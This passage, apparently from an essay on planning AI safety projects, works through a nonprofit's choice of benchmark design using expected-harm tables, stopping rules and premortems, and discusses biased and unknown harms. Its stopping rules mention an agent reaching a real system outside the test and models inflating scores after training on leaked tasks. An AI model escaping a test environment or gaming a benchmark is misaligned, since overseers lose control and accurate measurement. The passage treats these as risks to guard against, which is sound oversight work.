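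| Design | Benefit | Expected harm | Net | Net if the harm is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company receives 500 tasks | 12 | 10.8 | +1.2 | −96 |
| 500 private tasks | 9 | 1.8 | +7.2 | −9 |
| 100 private tasks | 6 | 0.36 | +5.6 | +2.4 |

The larger private test has the highest expected value if the estimates are right. The smaller one is worth 1.6 units less but would still do more good than harm even if the nonprofit had underestimated the harm tenfold. Because the estimates are largely guesses, the nonprofit chooses the smaller test and sends the company its new terms. If the company will pay only in return for the tasks, the nonprofit should turn the money down.

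Before signing, it writes down when it will stop.

| What somebody observes | What happens |
|---|---|
| A model scores at least 15 points higher on the old tasks than on 100 new ones of equal difficulty | The nonprofit retires the old tasks and publishes the gap |
| An agent reaches a real system outside the test | All runs stop that day, and the nonprofit tells the system's owner |
| The company asks to delay or change a score | The nonprofit publishes on schedule and takes no more of its money |
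| Twelve months pass | The project ends unless the board reads a new outside review and votes to continue |

If a model's true success rate is about 50% on both sets, chance alone would produce a 15-point gap about 2% of the time. The first condition can therefore detect a large leak fairly reliably, but only after a company has trained on the tasks. The outside reviewer can suspend the test, and the project's director can't overrule her.

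### Unknown harms and biased estimates

All four methods depend on what the people involved already know. Stratil and colleagues (2024) describe wells in Bangladesh that reduced deaths from diarrhoeal disease but exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful levels of arsenic in the groundwater. A team that didn't know about the arsenic could have held a sincere premortem and never mentioned it.

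Some precautions, such as the monitoring that OpenAI's 2026 hacking test lacked, work even if nobody correctly predicts what will go wrong. Starting with a small version of the action also limits the damage from unforeseen harms.

People who want the project to go ahead are harder to deal with, because they often supply the estimates. In the example, changing the 30% chance of speeding up AI to 3% would reduce the expected harm of the original offer to about 1.1 units. The benefit would then be 11 times the harm, so the offer would pass Saunders's test with no change to the contract. Outsiders should therefore make their own estimates before they see the team's.

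Teams can also go through the steps and ignore the results. If one plan in five needs a major change, the chance that ten plans in a row need none is about 11%, so a funder whose reviews have never changed a plan should be suspicious. Funders could also run the missing experiment on premortems by asking a random half of their applicants to hold one before submitting a final plan. Judges who don't know which applicants did so would then count the serious harms that each plan fails to address. This would show whether premortems improve plans for AI safety projects, though not whether the projects go on to do less harm.
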